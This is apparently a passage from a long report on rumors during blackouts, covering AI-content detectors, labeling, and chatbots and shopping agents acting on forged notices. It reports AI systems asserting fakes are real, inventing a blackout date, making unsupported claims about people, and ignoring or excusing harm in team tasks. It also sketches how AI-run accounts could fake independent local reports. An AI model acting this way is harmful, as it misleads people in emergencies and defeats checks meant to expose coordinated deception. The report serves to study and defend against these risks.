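Most detectors could not tell the human versions from the AI ones. Fourteen setups scored between 40 and 52 percent on the same kind of scale used for the video detectors. OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, flagged 39.0 percent of AI posts and 37.8 percent of human posts. After the researchers adjusted the fourteen setups to limit false alarms to about 5 percent, the best caught 3.6 percent of the AI posts.

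Proofreading made little difference to the scores, partly because the AI model left about half the posts unchanged. This is good for people who use AI to correct a call for help written in a second language. Emotional wording had a larger effect. One detector caught 3.0 percent of the AI posts, but only 1.1 percent when they expressed fear, sadness, anger or hope, although the facts and the author were the same. The drop matters little in practice because the detector caught so few posts either way, but it indicates that the detector was responding to style.

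Retraining OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its score to 82 percent, but much of the gain came from accidental differences in formatting. For example, about 11 percent of the AI posts contained a stray retweet mark, while none of the human posts did. When the task was to distinguish original human posts from plain AI posts, a simple program that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags and length, scored 78 percent, compared with 73 percent for the retrained detector. When Zhou and Zhan removed the formatting clues and trained the detector again, it scored 59 percent.

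A rescue team could not use even a perfect AI detector to tell whether a post is true. The AI posts in this test were meant to repeat true facts, and a human can make up a report of a collapsed bridge. Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truth Discovery*, propose assessing false claims by how believable they are and how much harm they could do. One of their examples is the claim that a $750 payment from the US disaster agency FEMA was a loan, which could stop survivors from applying. Language models matched human ratings of such claims better than older classifiers did, especially when given examples that people had already rated.

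### Why a good detector can still mislead

Suppose a power company collects 1,000 posts about damage, 50 of them fake. Its detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of real posts. It performs far better than the detectors in the tests above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

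Of the 140 flagged posts, 95 are real, so a flagged post is more likely to be real than fake, despite the detector's apparent accuracy of 90 percent. Because real posts outnumber fakes by 19 to one, the detector flags more real posts than fakes even though it wrongly flags only a small share of the real ones.

If the company deletes every flagged post, it loses 95 real reports, perhaps including one about a live wire across a school path. Checking all 140 flagged posts, by calling the people who posted them or looking at a nearby camera, would take almost 12 hours of staff time at five minutes each. The company would use that time better by checking the most dangerous claims first, whether or not the detector had flagged them.

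At OSM-Det's actual error rates, if AI wrote all 50 fakes, the company would flag about 20 fakes and 359 real posts. About 5 percent of the flagged posts would be fake, the same share as in the whole collection, so the flags would barely help the staff find fakes.

During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, residents posted requests for rescue with their addresses. Wrongly flagging a real request like these as fake could do more harm than sending rescuers on a wasted trip. Zhou and Zhan conclude that AI-text detectors should not be used to decide which disaster reports get through, and recommend looking for corroboration and accountable sources.

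### What AI labels do to belief

Platforms can also label images as AI-generated. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) showed 26 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post paired a true or false claim with an image made by either AI or a person.

Labeling AI images made people less likely to believe the false claims they illustrated, as intended, but it also reduced belief in true claims with AI images. When other posts carried labels, people were more likely to believe false claims with unlabeled human-made images, presumably because they took the lack of a label as a good sign.

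That side effect is a particular problem in outages, where recycled footage is common. An accurate AI labeling system would not label the escalator photograph from the Iberian blackout, and a viewer who had just seen several labeled fakes might trust the photograph more because it had no label.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a similar but small effect among 877 German Instagram users. Labels lowered belief in labeled AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabeled images by about a fifth as much. Whether labeling helps overall depends on what people see. If a feed contains one labeled fake and ten misleading photographs without labels, the small increase in belief applies to all ten photographs.

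A labeled message can also keep much of its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that fake videos still influenced people who had received a warning. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a survey experiment with British adults in which labels on text made it seem less accurate and less interesting but did not significantly change support for the policy it described. Someone could likewise doubt a labeled video about contaminated water and still fill the bath as an easy precaution.

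Few of these experiments are relevant to how people share in a hurry. Research summarized in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that warnings about disputed content modestly reduce people's intention to share it. Time pressure probably weakens judgment. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge headlines quickly while doing a memory task, then let them reconsider. People believed fewer of the false headlines after reconsidering. The experiment measured belief rather than sharing, so it can't show how many more false warnings people would forward when their phone battery is low.

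### Doubting genuine evidence

The reviewers of the crisis clips judged 22.8 percent of the real ones to be AI-generated. Such mistakes add to the liar's dividend, because some viewers would already be inclined to believe a power company that dismissed a real video of its burning substation as fake.

People can judge a collection differently just because they know it contains fakes. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which humans wrote every Airbnb profile, but the researchers attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

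Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested false denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but the tactic was largely ineffective when there was video. Video may become less effective against such denials as generated video improves. The results also may not apply to power companies, since people may not feel the loyalty to them that they feel to politicians.

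During an outage, people who can see the substation are best placed to resist a company's false denial of what a video shows. Others have only the video and the company's statement, and they may have been told all afternoon, correctly, that several other pictures of the blackout were fake.

### From belief to action

Raman and colleagues (2020) studied false messages meant to change when households use electricity. They surveyed people about whether they would follow such a message and forward it to friends, and modeled what might happen to a city's grid if many did. In some cases when the grid was already heavily loaded, the combined change in demand could cause a blackout.

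Their result is a dated warning about a possible mechanism. The survey came before today's chatbots and voice cloning, and it recorded what people said they would do. Some who said they would change their routine might have forgotten, been at work, or noticed that the message looked odd. On the other hand, a message like this can change what people do without frightening them, as can a rumor that starts a run on fuel.

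### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments usually knew they were looking for fakes. In one small study that Ramos reviewed, people recognized an AI conversation partner 85 percent of the time when they had been told beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52 percent when they had not. Someone trying to find out whether a relative's hospital has power may not think to ask who made a video about it.

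Someone watching a video during an outage would be judging it under worse conditions than the volunteers who judged the speaking videos. The volunteers could replay each clip up to ten times. They weren't cold, stuck in an elevator, or worried about their batteries, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Fear might make people more careful about a claim that affects their family, or make them forward it before checking. None of these tests measured which is more likely.

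Other omissions make people look more gullible in tests than they would be during a real outage. Most tests have people work alone on a fixed set of items, as *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) points out in its study of a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious media together. Neighbors can also compare what they know, and one of them may work for the power company. They can look outside too, and even a perfect fake video of a fire at the end of the road will convince few people who can see that nothing is burning there.

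## Chatbots and AI agents during an outage

Someone who can't see a substation may ask a chatbot whether it is on fire. A wrong answer misleads that person, and AI systems can also spread the rumor to others. Personal agents can act on what they read online by messaging relatives or ordering supplies. Chatbots have made documented mistakes in emergencies, but predictions about how agents would behave in an outage are mostly inferred from tests on other tasks.

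### Asking a chatbot what is true

X users now commonly ask the platform's built-in chatbot, "Hey @Grok, is this true?" The Sun Malaysia's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* reports that during India's four-day conflict with Pakistan in 2025, people who asked a chatbot to check claims encountered more falsehoods. Platforms had been cutting back on human fact-checkers, so people had fewer other ways to verify what they read.

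In March 2026, during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, an AI-generated video of missiles striking Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts and drew tens of millions of views. *Fake satellite imagery and AI war clips reach hundreds of millions* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that Grok told users the video was real and cited Newsweek and Reuters as support. The citations made the mistake worse, because a hurried reader is likely to trust those names without opening the articles. Even an accurate report of an attack doesn't show that a particular clip is genuine. A chatbot that searches by subject could easily mistake such a report for confirmation of the clip, though it is unclear whether that happened here.

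These cases, such as Grok's mistake about the Huntingdon train picture, show that such errors occur but not how often. People publicize a chatbot's mistakes far more than its correct answers. General-purpose AI models did poorly in Liang and colleagues' test of crisis videos, which measured a related skill. A chatbot that can search the web might do better if it finds a fact-check, or worse if it finds more copies of the fake.

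The consequences also depend on the question. Most people who asked about the Tel Aviv video were probably onlookers with no decision to make, but someone who asks whether the tap water is safe may drink it a minute later.

### The blackout predicted for 27 April 2027

A chatbot can also start a rumor. According to a short article by Ostrov, someone asked a chatbot when to expect the next major blackout, and it answered that a global one could come on 27 April 2027. The chatbot mentioned solar storms, cyberattacks, aging infrastructure and power system failures, which can all cause blackouts but don't explain why one would happen on that particular day.

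The chatbot described its answer as speculative, but the date spread on social media. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reports that many users took the answer to a hypothetical question as a real warning. As in the Kellogg study of how rumors turn into "fact", people left out the uncertainty when they repeated the claim.

The story also changed as other publications picked it up. *Unfounded AI prediction of global blackout in 2027* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the forecast to "various AI tools", whereas Ostrov describes one user and one chatbot. Other people may have asked other chatbots the same question, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that several systems had reached the same conclusion independently. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, according to a label on the entry.

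El Cronista later cited the entry as a report, although the database carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views. The newspaper cited it to debunk the prediction, so the citation did little harm. Still, someone who now asks a chatbot about the predicted date may get an answer based on a newspaper's account of an AI-written summary of what a chatbot said. Asking a second chatbot is a poor check if it finds the same pages.

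### Why an information void is hard for a chatbot

A chatbot has to search for recent pages to answer a question about a substation that has just failed, because its training ended before the failure. Few such pages exist in the first minutes of an outage, and many of them contain guesses. The power company may not have published anything, or its website may be down.

The early pages also tend to repeat one another. On the day of the Iberian blackout, a chatbot searching at 16:10 could have found four news organizations blaming the "rare atmospheric phenomenon", all based on the same false statement. To avoid the mistake, it would have had to discover that the reports shared a source, which the editors had failed to do. Searching later might not have helped, because some of the articles stayed uncorrected for days.

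The chatbot then has to decide whether to answer at all, and its training can push it toward guessing. Suppose a developer's test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess can then only help the score. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, and p is the chance that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

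If a wrong answer loses three points, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. If it had four equally likely explanations for a blackout, it should decline to choose one. Under the first scoring rule, it would pick one anyway, and the user might never learn that it had only a one-in-four chance of being right.

A chatbot that declines to name a cause can still help. It could say that nobody has established the cause, give the time of the operator's last statement, and explain what to do with the food in the freezer.

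### When a chatbot is more useful

Chatbots should do much better once someone has published a complete and reliable explanation. For example, a chatbot that found FEMA's notices about its November alert test could have told a worried user that the date had been public for weeks and answered questions that a short official post did not cover.

A test on a different task suggests how much it can help to have the facts in one place. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had AI agents book urgent patients into a clinic whose calendar was already full. In some versions each patient explained everything in one call, while in others the same kind of information arrived over two to five calls. The table shows how often a single agent handling all the patients booked the urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for whoever had to move.

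| Model | Facts in one call | Facts spread over several calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 84.6% |

Three of the five models did much worse when the facts were scattered, while Opus 5 did about as well either way. The result gives a water company some reason to publish one dated notice with the affected districts and the safety advice, instead of spreading them over five posts, although booking appointments is different from answering questions about a blackout. A chatbot could then translate the notice or find the line about baby formula. The date matters because a chatbot could also repeat the notice after it has expired.

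### How AI accounts could fake agreement

A report of brown tap water is more credible if five neighbors make it separately than if only one does. Somebody who controls many accounts could imitate this by using a language model to give each account a name, a street and a way of writing. One account could ask whether the water looks odd, another could describe the smell, and a third could express doubt, then claim to have checked and agree. The differences in wording would make it harder for readers to notice that the posts had one author. A chatbot searching those posts might then tell a skeptical resident that several people in the area had reported the problem.

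The size of the effect depends on whether readers think the reports are independent. Suppose a resident puts the chance of contaminated water at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report is three times as likely to appear if the water really is contaminated. One report changes the odds to 3 to 9, which is a 25 percent chance. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 3 five times:

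(1/9) × 3⁵ = 27

Odds of 27 to 1 correspond to a chance of about 96 percent. If one person invented the rumor and ran all five accounts, four of the reports add no evidence, and the chance should be no higher than 25 percent. A resident who doesn't know that one person runs all the accounts could reason correctly and still become almost certain that the false rumor is true.

So far, this use of AI accounts in an outage is a forecast. Maldita.es documented coordinated posts by the Pravda network about the Iberian blackout, but those posts are not evidence that AI was running accounts that posed as local residents. AI agents have acted together online without permission. Paliskara and colleagues mention the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a group of agents that took over a public wiki. Those agents were working on a security task, not trying to persuade residents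 of a rumor. Simulations of rumor among AI characters also don't show how many real people AI accounts would persuade.

New accounts would also need an audience, and several of the Telegram channels that Pravda promoted lacked one. Many people in the affected area could check the posts against their own taps or ask neighbors they have known for years. The tactic would work better on relatives elsewhere, or with claims that residents can't check, such as what is happening inside a treatment plant.

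Agents can pass on invented claims even if nobody tells them to. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, agents for different users messaged one another to arrange a shared meal, booking or trip. In 58 percent of the runs with Opus 5 and 53 percent with Sonnet 5, the agents made at least one claim about a person that their information didn't support. An AI judge identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human judgments, so the exact figures are uncertain. In an outage, one household's agent might tell another that the family upstairs had lost its water when the family had not said so.

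Recommendation systems also relay rumors by selecting what people see. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that would recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of them misinformation. The program had to keep misinformation to 5 percent or less and reach at least five million views. No program could meet both goals. Even the 50 most popular articles totaled only about 4.3 million views, and 72 percent of them were misinformation.

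With four of the five models, a team of nine agents chose a recommender that selected 12 to 17 percentage points more misinformation than the one a single agent chose, or roughly six to nine more misleading articles in a list of 50. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the difference was only three points.

### Agents that can message and buy

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. According to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), it can send email, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. OpenAI introduced its own agents, called dots, the same month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain that each dot has a computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations, and that users decide what it may do on its own. In December, OpenAI extended dots to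 ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and promised that the agents would find ways to help before the user asks, according to its article *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

An AI agent might come across a blackout rumor that its owner has never seen. If the rumor is true, acting on it could help, for example, a disabled man who needs water delivered before the taps fail. But a false rumor could lead many agents to make the same mistake at once.

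This case and its numbers are hypothetical. A region has a million households, and 50,000 of them have asked an AI agent to keep the home supplied. At 5 p.m., a forged water company notice says the taps will run dry at midnight. Electricity and phones are still working. Local shops have 60,000 packs of bottled water, about three days' normal sales. Within minutes, every agent finds the notice and puts four packs in a shopping basket.

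| What happens next | Orders | Packs ordered | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can pay without asking | 50,000 | 200,000 | 333% |
| Owners must approve, and 30% do | 15,000 | 60,000 | 100% |
| The same, with a limit of two packs each | 15,000 | 30,000 | 50% |
| The same, but 40% of those owners lose their connection before approving | 9,000 | 18,000 | 30% |

In the first case, demand from just one household in 20 could be several times what the shops have in stock. This would be hurried buying rather than panic. The other households would then find bare shelves, and an agent that checked the stock might treat "sold out" as further evidence that the notice was genuine.

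People could cause the same shortage without AI, but usually more slowly. A rumor spread by word of mouth may take hours to reach half a city. If the water company denied the notice after 20 minutes, most people might hear the denial before they went shopping, but the agents could already have placed their orders.

Suppose the forged notice instead warned that a bank was about to fail, and each of the 50,000 agents recommended that its owner move $2,000 to another bank. If every owner did so, $100 million would leave the bank. The feature that connects ChatGPT to a user's bank accounts can only view balances and transactions, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*, so the owners would have to make the transfers themselves. Transfers would be easier in a banking scare than in a blackout because phones and the other bank would still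 be working.

### Whether agents would all do the same thing

The hypothetical depends on agents responding alike. An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives this some support. Groups of nine agents saw the same record and chose between options. Agents running on Anthropic's Haiku all chose option A, whatever else the researchers added to their instructions.

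With two other models, giving each agent a different private number raised the average number of completions in a group, from 6.00 to 7.25 for OpenAI's Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Google's Gemini. When all nine agents got the same number, Gemini's average rose only to 5.50 and Sol's fell to 5.12. Households also differ in ways their agents may know about, such as how much water is in the cupboard. Agents running on some models might spread out their decisions because of this, while those running on others might still all buy.

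Agents competing for the same scarce resource can also interfere with one another. Paliskara and colleagues compared separate agents for each user with a single agent serving everyone, across 77 scenarios and four kinds of task. In one, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Separate agents running on Opus 5 achieved only 30 percent of the best possible result, even though they could message one another, compared with 64 percent for a single agent. The separate agents had no instructions to harm anyone.

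This was partly because many agents never acted. In groups of four running on Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents acted at some point, but in groups of 16 only 10 percent did. This is evidence against a simple forecast of a run on water, since inactive agents don't buy anything. The tests also had at most a few dozen agents, all of which knew they were sharing something, while thousands of shopping agents would probably see only a store's web page.

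The shared meals and bookings are a closer parallel to a late correction. One user had made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honored these requests about twice as often as separate agents did. In 94 to 99 percent of completed group orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see it when making the decision only 47 to 67 percent of the time. A water company's denial could likewise reach an agent just too late to stop a payment.

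When the researchers repeated runs that had failed, Opus 5 got 45.5 percent right without any change and 73.1 percent right when the system blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. For an outage, developers could add a similar rule that makes an agent look for an official denial immediately before it buys emergency supplies.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied a different arrangement, in which several agents work for the same user. This matters because consumer products have started to divide tasks among agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro, for example, can put multiple agents on different parts of a task. When a household is preparing for an outage, one agent might find the notice, another choose the water and a third arrange delivery, and each might proceed as if another had checked whether the notice was real.

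The researchers found this kind of lapse when they asked agents to write a program for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to others. Across the models, differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted statistically for 84 percent of the gap. These differences explained the gap in the news task less clearly.

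Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole result and have another write the safety requirements for all the agents. A household could assign one agent to verify the reason for any emergency purchase. The study used only Claude models and deliberately put safety in conflict with cost, so it can't show how often a household's agents would fail to check a rumor.

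### What would limit the damage

At present, the strongest limit is that people have to approve purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system, initially for American Pro subscribers, that requires a security check for every purchase. The user sees the items and the total, then confirms with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Muse also needs separate approval for each purchase, even with a saved payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

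An owner who approves the purchase agrees to pay, but doesn't confirm that the rumor is true. Four packs of water cost little, and an owner with no time to investigate might sensibly approve them just in case. The owner would be more likely to catch the mistake if the request showed where the warning came from and whether the water company had confirmed it. OpenAI expects users to delegate more to their agents over time, so owner approval may become a weaker safeguard.

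Shops can set their own cap on packs per customer. This works whether a person or an agent places the order, though a household with several accounts could get around it. Steele reports that some retailers ban AI agents altogether, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, points out that fraud filters may block their payments. A filter that stops 10,000 mistaken orders would also stop the disabled man's order when the warning is real.

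Messages may be harder to limit than purchases because they cost almost nothing and can't run out of stock. A dot's texting feature can reach only its owner, so the dot can't use it to text a rumor to the whole family. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes describe a separate feature on some Macs that can send messages through Apple's Messages app, and Muse can send email.

In the affected area, a lost connection would stop many purchases by AI agents because their owners couldn't receive requests for approval. An agent might still be running on a computer in another country, with its order waiting. If service returned eight hours later, the owner could find a request to buy water because of a warning that a shortage would start at midnight. The owner would need to know that the warning was out of date before approving the purchase with a fingerprint.

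## Which crisis-communication practices hold up

An owner deciding whether a water warning is out of date needs an official message to compare it with. Emergency agencies had rules for writing such messages, correcting rumors and checking reports long before generative AI. Most of these rules are based on how worried people behave and how networks fail, which AI doesn't change. Others assumed that forgeries were slow or expensive to make, or easy to spot.

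Nobody has tested these practices in a long blackout full of synthetic media, so any verdict combines older evidence with inference about AI. A practice "holds" if the reason for it still applies, "holds if adapted" if it needs a change to keep working, and is "weakened" if easy forgery has undercut the reason for it.

### Speaking early

People without an explanation supply their own, and they compare later accounts with the first one they heard. *CERC* (2014), the crisis-communication manual of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), therefore advises officials to speak quickly and say what they know, what they don't know and how they are finding out. A shorter CDC checklist, *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, warns them not to over-reassure. An honest first statement can contain little information, for example, "The power is out across the region, we don't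 know why, and engineers are checking."

In the blackout of August 2003, American utilities said almost nothing for the first four to six hours, according to a crisis-communications executive quoted in PR News' *Blackout 2003 Postmortem*. He also found their websites unchanged for the first full day. Many people wanted to know whether terrorists had cut the power, and they didn't get an answer until President Bush made a statement. The critics in the article worked in public relations and had an interest in recommending more of it. The article doesn't measure rumor, and New York stayed calm, so it shows that the utilities failed to inform people but not that this caused harm.

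Evidence from Greece connects official silence more directly to rumor. *Rumors on the agenda* (Fine, Nord and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish review of rumor and crisis communication, describes a study of the 2016 refugee crisis there. Policies changed often and officials released little information, so asylum seekers relied on rumors. They could get information from smugglers more easily than from officials or aid workers. Refugees had less reason to trust the government than most people in a blackout do, but both groups need to know what will happen next.

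Speaking early is still good practice, but AI leaves officials less time to do it. The first forged report about the Iberian blackout appeared 23 minutes after the power failed, and a language model could write one in a minute. Officials who speak within ten or fifteen minutes can still often be first. If they don't yet know the cause, a dated statement saying so also gives chatbots something accurate to repeat.

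### Promising the next update

The CDC manual cites a rule from Rudolph Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, that leaders should promise only what they are sure of. A grid operator that can't promise when power will return can still promise a time for its next update. Warning researchers have long advised officials to announce when they will repeat a message, because a schedule keeps people's attention on the official source and gives rumors less chance to spread. This advice comes from experience with many disasters, but nobody seems to have measured its effect in a blackout.

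Announcing the time of the next update holds up as a practice if officials also announce the channel, because a forger who knows the time can publish a fake update then. Someone who receives "the three o'clock update" as a forwarded recording will then know which radio station to check.

### One account from several agencies

In the first hours of the 2003 blackout, Ohio blamed Canada, Canada blamed Buffalo and New York blamed Ohio. The organization that manages New York's grid did not hold a call with the utilities' communications departments until Sunday, after power had returned, PR News reports.

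Most people look for confirmation before they act, so conflicting statements delay them. They change channels, telephone relatives and watch whether the neighbors are leaving. Hearing the same message from several sources helps, so the aim is to have many speakers agree rather than to rely on a single spokesman.

Sources can also agree on something false, as when several newsrooms repeated one forged statement about the Iberian blackout. AI makes such apparent confirmations easier to produce. The practice holds up if each agency vouches only for its own service. The water company reports on water pressure, the grid operator reports on the grid, and the mayor repeats what they told her and names them. Offering a stranger's theory on television, as the US homeland security secretary did in November 2026, would break this rule.

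### Instructions that people can use

Sutton's testimony to Congress, *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (2025), lists five things every warning needs: the sender, the hazard and its effects, the place, the time, and what people should do to protect themselves. Only 8.5 percent of the alerts American authorities sent to phones from 2012 to 2022 included all five. Many of the alerts used jargon. In a study of wildfire messages, a significant share of people couldn't tell whether "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" meant they should get ready or leave at once.

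Sutton sells training in writing alerts, so she has a financial interest in the problem. Her count also covers only what the messages contained, not whether people acted on them. But she cites separate research in which 90-character alerts delayed action because they left out too much.

This finding seems to conflict with the CDC's advice to keep messages simple because people under stress take in and remember less. Officials can do both by using simple sentences that include everything people need. If a message warns only of "possible water disruption," people turn to neighbors and social media to find out which streets are affected, when, and whether to fill the bath. *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels* (Sutton and Kuligowski, 2019) offers templates for fitting research-based content into phone alerts and Twitter posts.

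A language model can turn an engineer's notes into a complete warning and translate it. It can do the same for a forger, so a complete, well-written notice no longer suggests that an official wrote it. Giving specific instructions is still good practice if officials add a message number, an expiry time and a place to verify the message. The number would show which of several delayed messages is the latest.

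### Telling people the bad news

Some officials withhold facts because they expect the public to panic, a mistake known as elite panic. The CDC manual says people are unlikely to ignore instructions and create chaos, and that hedging or hiding bad news makes the public more confused, angry and uncooperative. It also advises against using the word "panic" for people's efforts to protect themselves, since almost nobody believes they are panicking.

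Fear of a false alarm is another reason for delay. People tolerate false alarms fairly well when somebody explains why the danger did not arrive, but they become less tolerant when false alarms are frequent, disruptive and unexplained. If the danger is real, silence usually does more harm than a false alarm would have done.

Withholding details of an outage to keep them out of AI-generated fakes would mainly deprive the wider public of information they need to judge those fakes. AI does give officials a new reason for secrecy, since a true detail can make a fake more convincing. If the operator announces that the Mill Road substation has failed, somebody can generate a video of it burning. But the people on Mill Road already know that something has happened, and the forger may know too, even without an announcement.

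The rule against withholding facts holds except for facts that need protection, such as which sites have no guards. Fine and colleagues note that authorities can have good reasons for withholding security information, but that unexplained silence usually brings many rumors. Officials can say that they are withholding a detail and explain why.

### Answering a rumor or leaving it alone

Debunking means telling people that a claim already spreading is false. Fine and colleagues report that rumors are most likely to stop when official sources reject them early and forcefully. In 2012, more than 15,000 people in India fled their homes after false threats. In a study of those threats that Fine and colleagues also describe, people became significantly less likely to forward a rumor message after somebody criticized it. These findings indicate that challenging a rumor helps stop it, but not how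 many people a denial would reach or persuade in a blackout.

The same review recommends watchful waiting, in which officials monitor a rumor and prepare an answer before deciding whether to respond. A reply can draw attention to a claim that few people had seen.

A simple calculation shows how the two pieces of advice fit together. Let h be the share of people who will hear the rumor anyway, b the share of those who will believe it, and c the share of believers whom a denial would persuade. Let e be the share of everyone else who would come to believe the rumor after first hearing of it from the denial. If the denial reaches both groups equally, it reduces false belief when

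h × b × c > (1 − h) × e

In an example with invented figures, 40 percent of people who hear a rumor believe it, a denial changes the minds of half of those believers, and 2 percent of people who first hear the rumor from the denial end up believing it. The denial then helps if more than about 9 percent of people would have heard the rumor without it.

The formula leaves out how dangerous the claim is, because a false belief about the water does the same harm however a person came by it. Danger does affect how long officials can safely wait while they estimate h. They can monitor a theory about satellites for an afternoon, but they need to respond within minutes to a claim that the tap water is poisoned.

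AI makes it harder to estimate how many people have heard a rumor. A forged notice with ten human readers might also reach thousands of AI agents that search for local news. Officials also can't debunk every notice if somebody produces hundreds for different towns. They can avoid much of this problem by publishing the facts without repeating the rumor. For example, they could write: "Tap water in Eastport is safe to drink. The water company tested it at 15:10." This helps people who have heard any version of the rumor without spreading it to others. Debunking and watchful waiting both hold up if officials adapt them this way.

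Fine and colleagues advise acknowledging people's fears and treating rumors as misunderstandings, because attacking the people who spread them can backfire. A denial can still be forceful if it targets the claim.

### Prebunking and rumor-control pages

Prebunking has to anticipate rumors, and the ones that spread during outages are fairly predictable. Before storm season, a power company could warn customers to expect invented restoration times, false emergency numbers and confident early claims of sabotage. It could also tell them that it never gives restoration times through forwarded voice messages.

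Early notice alone does not prevent rumors. FEMA announced its November 2026 alert test eight weeks ahead, and the date became part of the rumor about a 90-day blackout. A prebunk would have addressed the likely misreading, for example by explaining that the test did not mean an emergency was coming. It is unknown whether that would have worked. General warnings that "anything could be fake" could add to the liar's dividend. Prebunking holds up if the warnings are specific and tell people where to find accurate information.

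A rumor-control page lists current rumors with official answers. Before such pages, people could call a telephone line to check a story. Police in Queensland used the hashtag #mythbuster for corrections on social media during floods, and Fine and colleagues consider this a success. But people have to think to look for a rumor-control page, and in a long blackout most people in the affected area can't open it.

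The page has become more useful to everyone else, including journalists, relatives abroad, chatbots and shopping agents. Each entry should open with the true fact, because a program that shortens "False: the water is contaminated" may drop the word "False". Forgers can copy the whole page, so officials should announce its address on the radio and print it on bills before an outage. With these changes, the practice works, mainly for people who still have an internet connection.

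### How official alerts prove their origin

A digital signature lets a machine check who issued a message. An agency keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software reduces each message to a short code, called a fingerprint, and uses the secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. The receiver's software recalculates the fingerprint and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If someone has changed "boil the water" to "drink the water", the fingerprints differ and the check fails. A forger without the secret key can't make a signature that passes.

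Not all American alerts travel in a form that allows this. Authorized agencies send them through a system that FEMA runs, and phone companies deliver them by cell broadcast. Radio and television stations can collect alerts over the internet, but they also listen for alerts from one another. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone networks, calls this arrangement a "daisy chain" in *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026). Coded tones in the broadcast specify the emergency, the area and the expiry time, and each station's equipment uses these codes to determine whether to repeat the alert, so a false alert at one station can spread to others.

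Intruders have exploited weak security at stations to air fake alerts, without needing AI. More than a decade ago, viewers in several states received an alert that "the bodies of the dead are rising from their graves" (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, FCC, 2026). In late 2025, hackers aired fake alert tones and obscene language on stations in Texas and Virginia, according to Radio Ink's *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio*. One group found 730 station servers that exposed the login page for alert equipment to the internet, and in a 2023 test about 23 percent of the equipment had outdated or unsupported software.

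In June 2026 the FCC ordered stations to replace default passwords, install security updates promptly and put their alert equipment behind a firewall. It also proposed requiring stations to authenticate every alert before transmitting it. Official alerts remain reliable if authorities close these gaps, because a realistic fake voice would be of little use to an intruder who can't get into the equipment.

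### The Hawaii missile alert

Authentication proves where an alert came from, but not that it is true. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the whole state a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. MPR News (2018) gives most of the timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert reaches phones, radio and television, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL" |
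| 8:09 | The agency tells Governor David Ige that the alert is false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8:24 | Ige repeats it on Twitter, after a delay he blamed on not knowing his password |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the alert system |

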